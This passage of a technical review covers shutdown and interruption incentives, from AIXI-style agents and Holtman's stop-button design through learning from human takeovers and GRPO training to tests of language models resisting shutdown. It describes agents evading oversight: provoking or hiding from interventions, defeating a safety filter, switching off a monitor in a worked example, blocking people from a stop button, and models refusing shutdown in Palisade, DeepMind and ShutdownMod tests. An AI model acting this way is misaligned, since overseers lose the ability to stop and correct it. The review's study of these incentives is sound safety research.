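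This agent ignores interruptions for the same reason that a planner with a model of executed actions does. Each environment on the list predicts observations from the actions in the history, but not which actions the agent will take. So the agent plans as if its next choices will be carried out, however much it learns about the button.

In the original design, a burst starts with probability 1/t. Interruptions make useful bursts rarer, and θ would have had to rise as slowly as 1 − 1/log(log t), under which the agent still ignores 38 per cent of signals after a million steps. Orseau and Armstrong raise the probability of a burst to √(t + 1) − √t, or roughly 1/(2√t). This allows the schedule

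θₜ = 1 − 1/log(t + 1),

which brings the share of ignored signals down to about 7 per cent after a million steps. (With natural logarithms the formula is negative at t = 1, so θ has to be set to 0 there.) Theorem 18 states that with this schedule the agent is safely interruptible, in the weak sense, in every computable deterministic environment.

The proof starts from the fact that the agent only moves down the list of environments and can't pass the true one, because no observation contradicts it. After a finite time, the agent therefore settles permanently on one environment. This may not be the true one, so Orseau and Armstrong have to show that the agent mostly follows the policy for the environment it settles on, and that this policy is good enough in the true environment.

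The first part holds because bursts become rare. In a million steps the agent starts about 1,000 of them, none longer than about 14 steps, so they take up at most 1.4 per cent of its time.

For the second part, suppose that the policy kept falling short of the best one by more than some fixed amount on a lasting share of steps. The assumed environment and the true one would then have to differ in a way that matters for reward. Orseau and Armstrong show that the best policy for one of the two would expose the difference within a fixed number of steps, τ. A random burst can do so by luck if it starts at such a moment, runs for τ steps without an interruption and happens to pick the right action each time. With m possible actions, the chance of this at step k is roughly

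(1/√k) × (1/log k)^τ × (1/m)^τ.

For large enough k, any fixed power of log k is smaller than the fourth root of k, so the chance of a lucky burst is at least a constant times 1/k^(3/4). These chances add up to infinity, so a lucky burst is certain to happen, and it rules out the environment the agent had supposedly settled on.

The argument requires a deterministic world, where one wrong prediction rules out an environment. If rain fell on the warehouse at random, every environment on the list would eventually mispredict the weather and be ruled out. The argument also gives only the weak guarantee.

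The proof gives no useful estimate of how long learning takes. In the two-state example, an agent that wrongly avoids the button falls short by 0.2, and τ is 5. The power of log k then drops below the fourth root of k only after about 10³⁹ steps. The agent would probably learn far sooner in such a small world, but it is uncomputable, so no real machine could run it.

Orseau and Armstrong offer the theorem as a counterexample to the claim that a superintelligent agent will resist shutdown because shutdown lowers its expected reward. The theorem does show that an agent can be good at learning and planning without resisting shutdown. But this agent ignores interruptions because of how its designers defined its plans, and a different planner with the same abilities could resist being interrupted.

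Permanent shutdown raises a separate problem, because survivorship bias leads AIXI to underestimate its risk of dying. Suppose it starts by giving equal probability to two environments that are identical except that one has a 10 per cent chance of killing it at each step. After surviving 20 steps, it gives the deadly environment a probability of only 11 per cent, even if that is the one it is in. Martin and colleagues point out that it becomes confident in this way only about actions it takes. If it expects jumping off a cliff to kill it, it never jumps and so never revises that expectation. A planner that started out expecting a stop button to be deadly could likewise avoid the button forever, even if no one had ever interrupted it.

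### Agents with memory

Agents with a memory, such as a recurrent neural network, can carry information from earlier steps in an episode. They can therefore detect that people are interrupting them and react within the same episode, without further training. Whether they have an incentive to react depends on how they were trained.

Under Q-learning with a log of executed actions, memory should make no difference. The agent's memories are part of its state, and the update target is still computed as if the agent will take the best next action. The agent could remember ten interruptions in the last hour and still value the next trip as if it would not be interrupted. This assurance is weaker in practice because long histories rarely repeat, so the guarantees for lookup tables no longer apply.

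Memory becomes useful when the agent is trained on total reward. Suppose that, in the two-state example, each episode has one supervisor, whom the agent always obeys. A quarter of supervisors stop the agent on every visit to the second state, and the rest never stop it. Without a memory, the agent has to treat all supervisors alike. Always taking the risky action then earns 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 1.33 = 1.83 on average, slightly more than the 1.8 from always taking the safe action.

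An agent with a memory can do better, earning 1.86, by taking the risky action until someone interrupts it and then avoiding that action for the rest of the episode. Such an agent looks safely interruptible until the first interruption, so a test has to include what it does afterwards in the same episode.

Knowledge about interruptions could also matter in an agent whose training update ignores them, if the agent uses its memory to build a model of its surroundings and plans with that model. It then matters again whether the model predicts from chosen or executed actions. Designers can keep the chosen action out of the memory, but the agent might still detect that it had done something it would not have chosen. A language model may have learned about shutdown from text before anyone interrupts it.

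### The blind-spot objection

A planner that ignores interruptions falsely predicts that it will carry out whatever it decides next. One objection is that safe interruptibility depends on this error, and that a capable enough planner would correct it. The planner could learn from its own log that it stands still whenever someone presses the button, or read about the button in its design documents. It would then have the same reason to avoid the button as a planner trained on chosen actions.

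A theorem by Elliott Thornley, which *Revisiting the shutdown problem* restates, seems to support this. It concerns agents that can influence whether someone presses a shutdown button, and that choose by predicting each option's outcome. Such an agent prevents the press if it prefers what it expects when the button stays unpressed, and causes the press if it prefers what it expects afterward. Only an agent indifferent between the two has no reason to interfere.

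Holtman replies that the objection confuses the agent in the learning world with the one in the planning world. Only the planning-world agent has the reward function as its goal, and in its world the stop button does nothing. The program in the learning world simply follows a rule:

- In the mode "go", it takes the first action of the best plan in the planning world.
- In the mode "stop", it does nothing.

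Pressing the button switches the mode to "stop". A more capable learner makes the planning model more accurate in other respects, but the model still omits the stop, because the planner is meant to find the best plan for a world without one. A route planner set to ignore tolls will likewise keep ignoring them, however good its maps become. Thornley's theorem doesn't imply that this agent will interfere with the button either, since its plans have the same value whether or not anyone presses it. Everitt and colleagues also note that an agent whose model includes changes to itself could still choose its actions by the ignorant formula.

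The reply seems right for agents whose designers have built the model, the goal and the search as separate parts, because such an agent can predict something without taking it into account in its plans. The reply is less convincing for a neural network that has learned to plan internally, because its designers may not know which part to edit.

Separate parts also let designers choose which facts about a stop the agent plans with. For example, the robot should prepare for a nightly stop at 2 a.m. If its planning world includes the stop, it will choose the half-hour job worth 4 over the longer job that the stop would ruin. But if its model also predicts that jamming the clock prevents the stop, it will jam the clock and earn 10. Holtman's general method cuts or redirects the links through which the agent's actions could gain reward by changing a signal. With this method, the robot's planning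 world would contain a 2 a.m. stop that no action can move or cancel.

Holtman adds two automatic stops to the button. One halts the agent after a fixed time, in case its supervisors can no longer act. The other halts it when the return it expects in the planning world exceeds a set limit, which could mean it has found a way to become dangerously powerful. A planner calculates its expected return before it acts, so the second stop can halt it before it takes the first step of such a plan.

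### How the stop can get back into the plan

Whether the planner avoids the stop button may depend on which command the training data records during a stop. In Holtman's design, the program issues a "do nothing" command when someone presses the button, and the log records that command. Many physical stops instead cut power to the motors after the program has told them to move. If the log still records the order to move, the model learns that moving has no effect while the button is down, which gives the planner a reason to avoid the button. Designers have to make sure the log records "do nothing" whenever the power is off.

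Even then, the model has to predict what would happen if the agent kept moving with the button down, and an agent that always obeys has no examples of this. The model could predict that the motors would work as usual or that nothing would move, and both predictions fit the log equally well. Holtman requires the model to be accurate for every combination of state and action, and expects that random exploration and a preference for simple models will usually achieve this. But a stopped agent doesn't explore unless it ignores some presses, as Orseau and Armstrong's agents do.

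A very detailed model could also include the agent's own computer. Holtman describes how such a model might predict the motors' movements from what the simulated computer does instead of from the action the planner is considering. The model could then match every step in the log and still be useless for comparing plans. If the simulated computer also contained the stop mechanism, the planner's predictions would include interruptions.

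The simulated people in an agent's planning world can also give it a reason to block access to the button. Holtman gives the example of an agent that makes paperclips and considers threatening people until they help. The button does nothing in its planning world, but the simulated people behave like real ones, who would reach for the button before giving in. The agent may therefore predict that its threat will work better if it first blocks their access. This incentive disappears if the supervisors reach the button before the agent can stop them in every scenario the planner can simulate.

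In Holtman's earlier simulations, operators could correct an agent's reward function through a terminal, but the terminal did not work in the planning world. The simulated people there physically attacked the agent because they had no other way to correct it, and this had unexpected effects on how the agent behaved in the learning world.

The agent may also build a second agent to help with its task. It has no reason to give the helper a stop button, because it plans as if stops do nothing, so a button would not improve any plan. Pressing the original button would then stop the first agent but leave the helper running. Holtman considers the general problem of stopping such helpers unsolved.

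## Human intervention during training

When people interrupt a robot that is still learning, they usually give it information about its task. A person takes over because the robot is about to make a mistake, and the person's movements often show how to avoid it. Designers therefore want the robot to learn from these interventions. Depending on how the designers record a takeover, the robot may learn to do the task without help, to provoke interventions or to evade them.

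### What the log keeps after a takeover

Suppose a robot arm receives a reward of 1 for placing a cup on a tray. If it moves slowly, it succeeds 70 per cent of the time. If it moves fast, the cup starts to slip, and the arm alone can save it only 20 per cent of the time. But a person takes over whenever the cup starts to slip, and always gets it onto the tray.

If the designers credit the arm's choice of speed with all the reward that follows, moving fast is worth 1 and moving slowly is worth 0.7. The arm therefore learns to move fast and let the cup slip so that a person finishes the job. Subtracting a penalty from the arm's reward for each takeover makes moving slowly the better choice once the penalty exceeds 0.3.

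The designers could instead record the person's movements as executed actions and use the arm's own next action in the update target, as in Safe Sarsa. The value of a slipping cup is then the reward the arm could expect from there without help. This value starts at 0.2 and rises as the arm learns the rescue from the recorded corrections. Moving fast has the higher estimated value only when the arm can save more than 70 per cent of slipping cups by itself.

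The correction can also serve only as a demonstration. In HG-DAgger, a common baseline, a person takes over at will and the program learns to copy what the person did. Because there is no reward, the program has no incentive to seek or avoid takeovers, but it also has no way to outperform the person. If the designers leave the takeovers out of the data, they lose their best examples of how to recover from a mistake, such as letting a cup slip.

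### A network that learns to block

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried to train agents without a single catastrophe, meaning an action the supervisor considers unacceptable even at the start of training. They slowed down three Atari games so that a person could check every frame. When the agent proposed a catastrophic action, the person sent a safe one to the game and penalized the agent for its proposed action instead of giving it the reward.

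The researchers also stored each state and proposed action with a label for whether the person had blocked the action. After about 4.5 hours, they trained a neural network on these labels, and it took over the blocking permanently. They set its threshold to miss as few catastrophes as possible, even though this meant blocking some actions unnecessarily.

In Pong, the agent had to keep its paddle away from the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders it had to avoid shooting its own barriers, and in Road Runner it had to avoid losing a life on the first level. Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With oversight there were none in Pong or Space Invaders, and deaths in Road Runner fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. However, one agent in Road Runner learned to defeat an early version of the filter. Label quality also mattered. After the researchers spent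 20 minutes correcting mistakes in 20,000 labelled frames, the retrained network let through a twentieth as many deaths.

Penalties without blocking worked less well. The agents still occasionally caused catastrophes, even though the penalty in Pong and Road Runner was larger than anything they could gain in an episode. Saunders and colleagues traced this to forgetting. An agent that had mastered Pong still attempted the forbidden move about once in 80 episodes, apparently because its network kept changing and lost what it had learned from old penalties. When they turned off learning and made the agent always take its preferred action, the attempts stopped. A penalty can therefore make interventions rare, but removing the supervisor can still be unsafe.

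The researchers calculate the cost of labelling as

C = t × ρ × N,

where t is the time a person needs per observation, ρ (rho) is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and N is the number of catastrophic examples that the network needs. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which comes to a little over four hours. But once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, ρ rose to about 100,000. Collecting the same 120 examples from such an agent would take 110 days.

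Penalties make the blocker harder to train, because they teach the agent to stop producing the examples the blocker needs. Saunders and colleagues suggest using agents that seek out catastrophes early on, possibly in a simulator, and calling on the person only when the agent gets close to danger.

Another early design trained the agent on safe actions instead of penalties. According to *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018), it used a classifier to detect unsafe states and hand control to a safe policy trained on human demonstrations. The system then stored the safe policy's steps in the memory of a deep Q-learning agent, which could learn from them like any other off-policy data.

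### Intervention as the only reward

Designers often can't write down a reward for what they want, such as a neatly unfolded cloth. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) derives the reward from human interventions instead. The step just before a person takes control gets a reward of −1, and every other step gets 0. An off-policy algorithm then learns from all the steps, including those the person controlled.

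RLIF relies on people being better at noticing mistakes than at correcting them. If a safety driver slams on the brakes just before a collision, a program that copied the driver would learn to brake hard at the last moment. Under RLIF, the penalty for the intervention lowers the value of the actions that led to the emergency, so the car can learn to avoid it.

In simulation, the researchers modelled the supervisor with two policies. The expert policy supplies the corrections, while a reference policy, which may be much better, judges when they are needed. With a probability β of about 0.95, the supervisor takes over if

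Q(s, expert's action) > Q(s, agent's action) + δ,

where Q is the reference policy's action value and δ (delta) is the size of error that the supervisor tolerates. Otherwise the supervisor takes over with probability 1 − β, as a false alarm.

The table shows results with the weakest experts, whose own scores were 10 to 20 per cent of the reference score. Results for the pen task are success rates, and the others are scores on a scale where 100 is a reference expert's performance.

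| Task | RLIF, takeovers follow errors | RLIF, random takeovers | HG-DAgger | Copying demonstrations only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating a pen | 64 | 28 | 29 | 54 |
| Walking | 103 | 19 | 12 | 44 |
| Hopping | 108 | 75 | 25 | 65 |

RLIF did far better than its experts when the takeovers followed errors. Each run started with 10 to 50 demonstrations, so RLIF didn't learn from interventions alone. In two of the three tasks, RLIF with random takeovers did worse than simple copying of demonstrations, so badly timed interventions can be worse than none. The quality of the supervisor's judgement also mattered. With the weakest walking expert, the score fell from 103 to 67 and then 34 as the researchers replaced the reference policy with worse ones.

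They then tested RLIF with a person supervising a real robot arm. After about 20 minutes, the arm fitted a peg into a tight hole in all 20 test trials. It also learned to unfold a cloth with a 95 per cent success rate.

Luo and colleagues prove a limit on how far the learned policy can fall short of the best one:

shortfall ≤ min(reference's shortfall, expert's shortfall) + δε / (1 − γ),

where ε is a measure of how often the learned policy departs from the other two. The minimum means that someone who judges well but performs badly can still train a good policy. For HG-DAgger-style imitation, the corresponding limit contains only the expert's shortfall. The last term can be large, because small tolerated errors add up over many steps. With γ = 0.99, it is 100 times δε.

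The proof assumes that whether the supervisor intervenes depends only on how bad the action is, so an agent in this model can't make its errors harder to notice. RLIF also does not reward the agent for the task itself. Any behaviour that people leave alone earns the maximum reward of 0, so they have to intervene when the robot is idle as well as when it is clumsy.

### Charging the agent for takeovers

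Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, combine demonstrations with a penalty for takeovers. Their method, HACO, trains an agent to drive a simulated car without a task reward. A person sits at a steering wheel and takes over when the car gets into danger. HACO records both the person's action and the one the agent had chosen, then raises the estimated value of the person's action and lowers that of the agent's.

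At the first step of each takeover, the agent also incurs a cost of

1 − cos(angle between its action and the person's).

Each action combines steering and acceleration. The cost formula compares only the direction of the agent's action with that of the person's, so the cost is 2 if the agent accelerates straight ahead while the person brakes, and 0 if both brake, even if the agent brakes much too gently. A second value function estimates the total future cost, and the policy is trained to keep that total low.

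Li and colleagues tested other charges in one run each, because people's time was limited. The full method has an average from three runs.

| Charge for a takeover | Success on new roads | What the car learned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | To drive straight towards the edge of the road |
| 1 each time | 0% | Not to move |
| Based on the difference in actions | 83% | To drive to its destination |

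HACO trains a driving agent with a person who can take over the car. Without a penalty for these takeovers, the agent learned to cause them. "Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization" explains that the value estimates describe the person and the agent driving together, so the agent can score well by leaving the driving to the person. HACO's lack of a task reward probably also matters. High values first arise in states where people take over, and the updates then spread them to the states that lead there.

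The proposed explanation for the car's failure to move is human reaction time. A person may take over a moment after the mistake, when the car is already correcting it, and a fixed penalty then punishes the correction. The cosine formula reduces this problem because a correct action will usually resemble the person's.

HACO needed 30,000 steps, or about 50 minutes, and the person drove for roughly 8,300 of those steps. The car had about 30 collisions during training. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent, rewarded for driving and penalised for collisions, reached a similar success rate of 82 per cent, but it needed a million steps and had almost 2,800 collisions. HACO's cars drove cautiously and often gave way at junctions. Li and colleagues attribute this to the person usually slowing the car to rescue it.

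### Corrections without a charge

The robot-learning system HIL-SERL learns from human takeovers without penalising them. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu et al., 2024) introduced the system and used it to train robot arms on tasks such as inserting a memory card and assembling a shelf. A classifier uses camera images to detect when the task is complete and then gives a reward. The system stores the person's corrections in two memories, one for demonstrations and one for ordinary experience, but stores steps that the robot controlled only in the second. Each training batch draws half its steps from each memory, so corrections get extra weight.

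The critic's target uses the executed action, then a next action sampled from the robot's current policy. Safe Sarsa's target has the same form, so in principle the robot should learn neither to seek nor to avoid takeovers. But Luo and colleagues warn against repeatedly giving long corrections that end in success, because these make the value estimates too high, especially early in training. The robot could then be drawn to situations where people usually rescue it.

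Most tasks took between 1 and 2.5 hours of training. The robots then succeeded without human help in every test trial, usually 100 per task. Policies trained by imitation succeeded in 49.7 per cent of trials on average. In most tasks, these policies were trained with HG-DAgger and a similar number of corrections. Corrections made a large difference in some tasks. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, the success rate was 48 per cent for inserting the memory card and zero for assembling a car dashboard. The success rate for flipping an object in a pan, where correcting the robot in mid-movement is impractical, was 100 per cent without corrections.

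The share of steps under human control fell to zero during training, although the robot was not penalized for being corrected. This was partly because the supervisors chose to step in less as the robot improved, but the robot also no longer needed their help, since it scored perfectly in tests without it. Penalizing takeovers is therefore not necessary to make them rare, at least if the reward already covers the task.

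Researchers have since extended this approach. *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025) applies learning from interventions to mobile robots. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) lists recent systems that use human corrections. RaC learns from them how to recover from errors in long tasks, and HAPO uses them to steer large pretrained robot models away from poor movements. *ReF-HIL* (2026) starts with 20 demonstrations per task and adds corrections while the robot practises. Its tests cover five tasks on a real arm, including handling soft objects, and measure the final policies without human help.

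In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a second learning agent decides when to intervene, what correction to make and when to return control, while a person can still take over from both. The person therefore has to watch much less. But the second agent learns alongside the robot, so if it fails to recognise a type of error, the robot may never be corrected for it.

### Fewer mistakes or less detection

People intervene when they notice an error, so an agent can reduce interventions by making fewer errors or by making its errors harder to notice. Designers want only the first, but a penalty for interventions can reward both equally.

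Suppose a warehouse robot drops 10 boxes a day. A supervisor watching through a camera notices 60 per cent of the drops, and each time takes over and gives the robot a penalty of 1. The robot could halve the number of drops by gripping more firmly. It could also work behind the shelves, where the camera has a poor view, and halve the chance that the supervisor notices a drop.

| | Boxes dropped | Chance of notice | Penalty | Drops nobody noticed |
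|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 10 | 60% | 6 | 4 |
| Firmer grip | 5 | 60% | 3 | 2 |
| Behind the shelves | 10 | 30% | 3 | 7 |

Both changes halve the penalty, but one leaves 2 unnoticed drops a day and the other leaves 7. The supervisor records 3 interventions a day in either case, so a falling intervention rate is poor evidence that a robot is improving.

The robot learns whichever change loses it less reward. If a firmer grip slows it down and loses it 2 units of reward a day, while the detour behind the shelves loses it 1, the robot will learn to work behind the shelves.

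A robot's incentive to evade detection is strongest when it makes many errors. If it makes e errors and each has a chance d of being detected, the expected penalty is e × d. For the robot above, with 10 errors and a detection chance of 0.6, lowering that chance by ten percentage points reduces the penalty by e/10, or 1, while preventing one error reduces it by only d, or 0.6.

A supervisor who misses errors at random causes much less trouble. If the supervisor is equally likely to notice any error, the robot can lower its penalty only by making fewer errors. This fits the lunar-landing tests by Pronovost and colleagues, where missed stops did little harm. The problem arises when the robot's behaviour affects how likely the supervisor is to notice an error.

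None of the experiments with RLIF, HACO or HIL-SERL showed this kind of evasion, but they gave the agents little opportunity for it. In the peg task, for example, a robot arm worked for at most five seconds at a time while the person correcting it watched. The gridworlds with an off switch and the Simulation-Oversight task are better tests because their designers included a way to escape oversight.

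To tell the two kinds of improvement apart, evaluators need a measure of errors that doesn't depend on the supervisor. In HACO's tests, the simulator counted every collision. The trained car averaged 0.79 collisions per episode, compared with 0.16 for a human driver, so it made many more mistakes than the drop in takeovers might suggest.

A similar measure could remove the incentive. Suppose reviewers check a randomly chosen share p of the warehouse recordings, find every drop that the supervisor missed, and charge c for each. The expected charge per drop is then

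d × 1 + (1 − d) × p × c.

If p × c = 1, this equals 1 whatever the value of d. Reviewing a tenth of the recordings and giving a penalty of 10 for each missed drop found would meet this condition, and the robot would no longer gain by working behind the shelves. The reviewers would need a view that the robot can't obstruct, and rare penalties of 10 would make learning noisier than regular penalties of 1.

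### Whether to penalise interventions

The case for penalizing an agent when a human intervenes is strongest when the reward leaves something out. In ordinary Pong, the reward doesn't discourage moving the paddle to the bottom of the screen. An agent that never learned its moves were being blocked would have no reason to stop trying, and the supervisor would have to block it for as long as it played. For tasks like unfolding a cloth, interventions may be the only practical source of reward. A penalty also saves people work and, as HACO's results suggest, can stop an agent from relying on people to rescue it.

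Hiding interventions from the learner makes more sense when the reward already accounts for the mistake. A robot arm that drops a cup loses its delivery reward, so an added penalty for being interrupted mostly gives it a reason to avoid correction. Hiding interventions also keeps the robot from being penalised for a supervisor's false alarms and slow reactions.

Langlois and Everitt give another reason, which applies when people supervise an agent only during training. If someone keeps a self-driving car from leaving the road while it learns, its policy shouldn't come to rely on their help, because they won't be there after training. Hiding the overrides prevents this reliance only if the car still learns what happens without them, unlike the robot that people always stopped at the top of the staircase.

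Hiding interventions from the agent doesn't correct a faulty reward. The fault stays visible, as in the Simulation-Oversight task, but someone has to keep watching the agent until the designers fix the reward, and missing even one intervention may be unacceptable if the mistake is dangerous.

Designers can sometimes avoid the choice by penalising the mistake instead of the takeover. If a floor sensor detected every dropped box, the warehouse robot would receive the same penalty for dropping one behind the shelves as in front of the camera, and designers could then leave the supervisor's interventions out of its reward.

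## Language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning

A language-model agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools. A coding agent, for example, reads a program's files, edits them and runs tests. Developers often train these agents on the results of whole attempts. The model tries a task several times, a program scores each attempt, and a training update makes the text of the higher-scoring attempts more probable. If someone stops an attempt early, it often has no result to score, and the developers have to decide what score, if any, to give it.

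### Why the Q-learning guarantee does not apply

A language model writes its text in tokens, which are about the length of a short word, and each token is an action. In a common training method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model makes a group of attempts at the same task. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives the advantage of each attempt as

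advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation.

The update then raises the probability of every token in an attempt if the advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. PPO instead trains a critic to estimate the expected score from each point in the text, and compares the actual score with that estimate.

Q-learning's target includes an estimate of the next action's value, which protects it from interruptions. GRPO has no such estimate. Like REINFORCE, it credits every token with the score of the whole attempt, including the effects of any interruption. PPO's critic doesn't solve this, because it learns to predict the scores of all attempts, including interrupted attempts.

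### A group of eight attempts

Suppose a coding agent makes eight attempts at fixing a bug. Four finish and score 1. People interrupt the other four, which score 0 because the program still fails its tests. The group's mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the finished attempts have an advantage of +1 and the interrupted ones −1. The update discourages every token of the interrupted attempts, even if the agent had just found the bug.

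Random interruptions by people mostly slow learning. Good work is as common in the interrupted attempts as in the finished ones, so the upward and downward updates to it cancel out on average. The bias appears when the model can affect whether it is interrupted. Suppose a monitoring program stops the agent, and in two of the eight attempts the agent switched the monitor off and finished. Of the other six, two finished anyway and four were stopped. The two attempts in which the agent switched off the monitor each have an advantage of +1, while the other six average −0.33.

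To calculate the resulting push, suppose the model switches off the monitor with probability 0.25, and that one parameter, the log-odds, controls this choice. Each attempt that switched it off contributes 0.75 times its advantage, and each of the others contributes −0.25 times its advantage. The total is

2 × 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × (2 × 1 − 4 × 1) = 2.

Developers can exclude the interrupted attempts from the update, but the result depends on when they do it.

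| Interrupted attempts | Advantage if finished | Advantage if interrupted | Push towards switching off the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score 0 | +1 | −1 | 2 |
| Excluded after the advantages are calculated | +1 | Not used | 1 |
| Excluded before the advantages are calculated | 0 | Not used | 0 |

In the second row, the zeros still lower the group mean, so finished attempts score above it. The update favours attempts that switched off the monitor because they make up half of the finished attempts but only a quarter of the group. In the third row, all four attempts in the group have the same score, so the model learns nothing from them.

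A programmer can easily implement the second row by accident. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula for leaving out attempts that ran out of space. The formula multiplies each attempt's part of the loss by 1 if the attempt ended properly and by 0 if it didn't. This removes the unfinished attempts from the loss, but the programmer also has to remove their scores from the group mean.

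### When exclusion brings the bias back

As with discarded episodes, the data are biased if people tend to stop attempts that are going badly, even when developers exclude interrupted attempts before calculating the advantages.

Suppose the coding agent succeeds 60 per cent of the time when it edits the existing program and 50 per cent of the time when it rewrites the program from scratch. Users don't stop failing edits, which are hard to spot, but they stop four out of five failing rewrites, which are obvious. Of 100 rewrites, 50 succeed, 10 fail without being stopped, and the 40 that users stop are left out of the data. The remaining 60 rewrites have a success rate of 83 per cent, so the agent learns to rewrite.

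Training is not safely interruptible if interrupted attempts score 0 or if they are dropped. Scoring them 0, as in the first row of the table, rewards the agent for avoiding interruptions. Dropping them creates the opposite incentive, because the agent isn't penalized for failures that people interrupt and so gains by failing in ways that people notice.

A fairer score for an interrupted attempt would be the one it would have earned if nobody had stopped it. GRPO has no value estimate to fill in that score, but for software tasks, developers could let a copy of the attempt continue in an isolated test environment and score the copy. This takes computing time, and it is unsuitable if the agent was doing something harmful that the test environment can't contain.

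### How published recipes treat cut-off attempts

Published training recipes describe length limits in much more detail than interruptions by people. The program cuts off an attempt when its text reaches a maximum length, usually before the model has answered. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics and programming problems that the model answers in a single response.

Training usually penalises these cut-off attempts. *DAPO* argues that this can punish sound reasoning merely for being long. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of training techniques for reasoning models, adds that the problem is greatest early in training. DAPO's first remedy, overlong filtering, leaves cut-off attempts out of the loss. This raised a model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 30 to 36 per cent. The second remedy, soft punishment, subtracts a penalty from the reward. The penalty grows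 from 0 at 16,384 tokens to 1 at 20,480, so a response of 18,432 tokens loses 0.5. Adding it later raised accuracy from 38 to 41 per cent.

Other recipes had mixed results with filtering. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), it helped in the first stage of training, when the response limit was about 8,000 tokens. In the last stage, when the limit was about 32,000, the model trained without filtering did better despite writing shorter responses. *UloRL* (2025) reports that response lengths rose rapidly with filtering, which led to a return to scoring cut-off attempts as 0. *VL Norm* (2025) reports the shortest responses with soft punishment and the longest with filtering, which it attributes to the lack of a penalty for filtered attempts.

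Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *EasyPPO*, show how far this can go. They trained a language model with PPO on programming problems, with a limit of 32,768 tokens. When they left cut-off attempts out of the updates to both the policy and the critic, the average score of the finished attempts rose, but the share of cut-off attempts approached 100 per cent. They prove, for an idealised critic, that this training maximises

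E[score | the attempt finishes],

which does not depend on how often attempts finish. A model that finished one attempt in a thousand and got it right would have a perfect score by this measure.

Their solution is to leave the cut-off attempts out of the policy's update but keep them in the critic's. The critic then predicts the average over all attempts. If finished attempts score better than that average, the policy's update favours finishing. In the idealised case, the update gains an extra term,

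(average score of finished attempts − average score of all attempts) × ∇ log P(finish).

In the example with eight attempts, the difference in brackets is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. This treatment gave the highest scores of the three Zhou and colleagues compared, although the scores still dropped sharply once. Without any filtering, the scores repeatedly collapsed.

The extra term is useful for a length limit because developers want the model to finish in time. If a person were stopping the model instead, the same term would reward it for finishing before the person could stop it, or for preventing the stop. The models in these studies could avoid the cut-off only by writing less, so the results show that training can change how often a model reaches a cut-off, but not that it teaches a model to disable one.

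### Tests of shutdown resistance

Palisade Research developed the best-known test of whether language models accept shutdown and reported its first results in 2025. A model solves a series of mathematics problems, requesting each one with a command. Partway through, it learns that the next request will shut it down. Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade published results for thirteen models in 2026, and counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

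According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown 88 to 95 per cent of the time. When instructed to allow shutdown, GPT-5 never resisted and o3 resisted 2 per cent of the time, but Grok 4 still resisted 72 per cent of the time. Grok 4's rate was 67 per cent when it was told to accept shutdown even if this interfered with the task, and 2 per cent when it was told that shutdown took priority over everything else.

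Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar test. The researchers counted a model as complying only if it requested the next problem immediately. They counted submitting answers early or looking around first as non-compliance, so a low compliance figure in the table does not mean the model usually sabotaged the shutdown. They ran 1,000 episodes per condition with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 500 with each of the OpenAI models.

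| Condition | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied | o3 and o4-mini complied |
|---|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% | Not reported |
| Told in advance to allow shutdown | 84% | Not reported |
| Told that shutdown takes priority over the task | 100% | 100% |
| The same, and told that the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% | 100% |
| Shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% | 100% |

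Even 1,000 episodes without a failure are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3 per cent. The researchers don't claim that their instructions would work in other settings, and they found Palisade's clarified instructions less effective than their own.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on more ordinary work. The researchers inserted a shutdown request into recordings of agents at work and observed how each model responded. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, in which agents fix bugs in real software; Terminal-Bench 2, in which they work through a command line; and SWE-chat, a collection of recorded sessions between developers and coding agents. The researchers used 50 tasks or sessions from each, with six kinds of request at ten points in the recording. The model could check a digital signature to confirm that the request was genuine.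 In an earlier version of the test on the first two sets, it had no way to check.

The table shows how often each model continued, postponed the shutdown or refused it.

| Model | SWE-bench, with check | SWE-bench, no check | Terminal-Bench, with check | Terminal-Bench, no check | SWE-chat, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 8.7% | 11.7% | 47.5% | 6.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 16.0% | 8.5% | 6.7% | 1.7% |
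| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 11.0% | 3.9% | 29.1% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 6.7% | 1.1% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 7.3% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 3.7% | 0% |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 3.7% | 0% | 23.0% | 0% |

Many of the refusals without a signature check may have been reasonable, because an agent shouldn't obey every message it reads. If it always stopped when told to, an outsider could easily stop it. Biyani and colleagues also hid unauthorised shutdown requests in files and query results that the agents read. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of the 32 requests, Grok 4.6 for 15, Fable 5 for one and Qwen for none.

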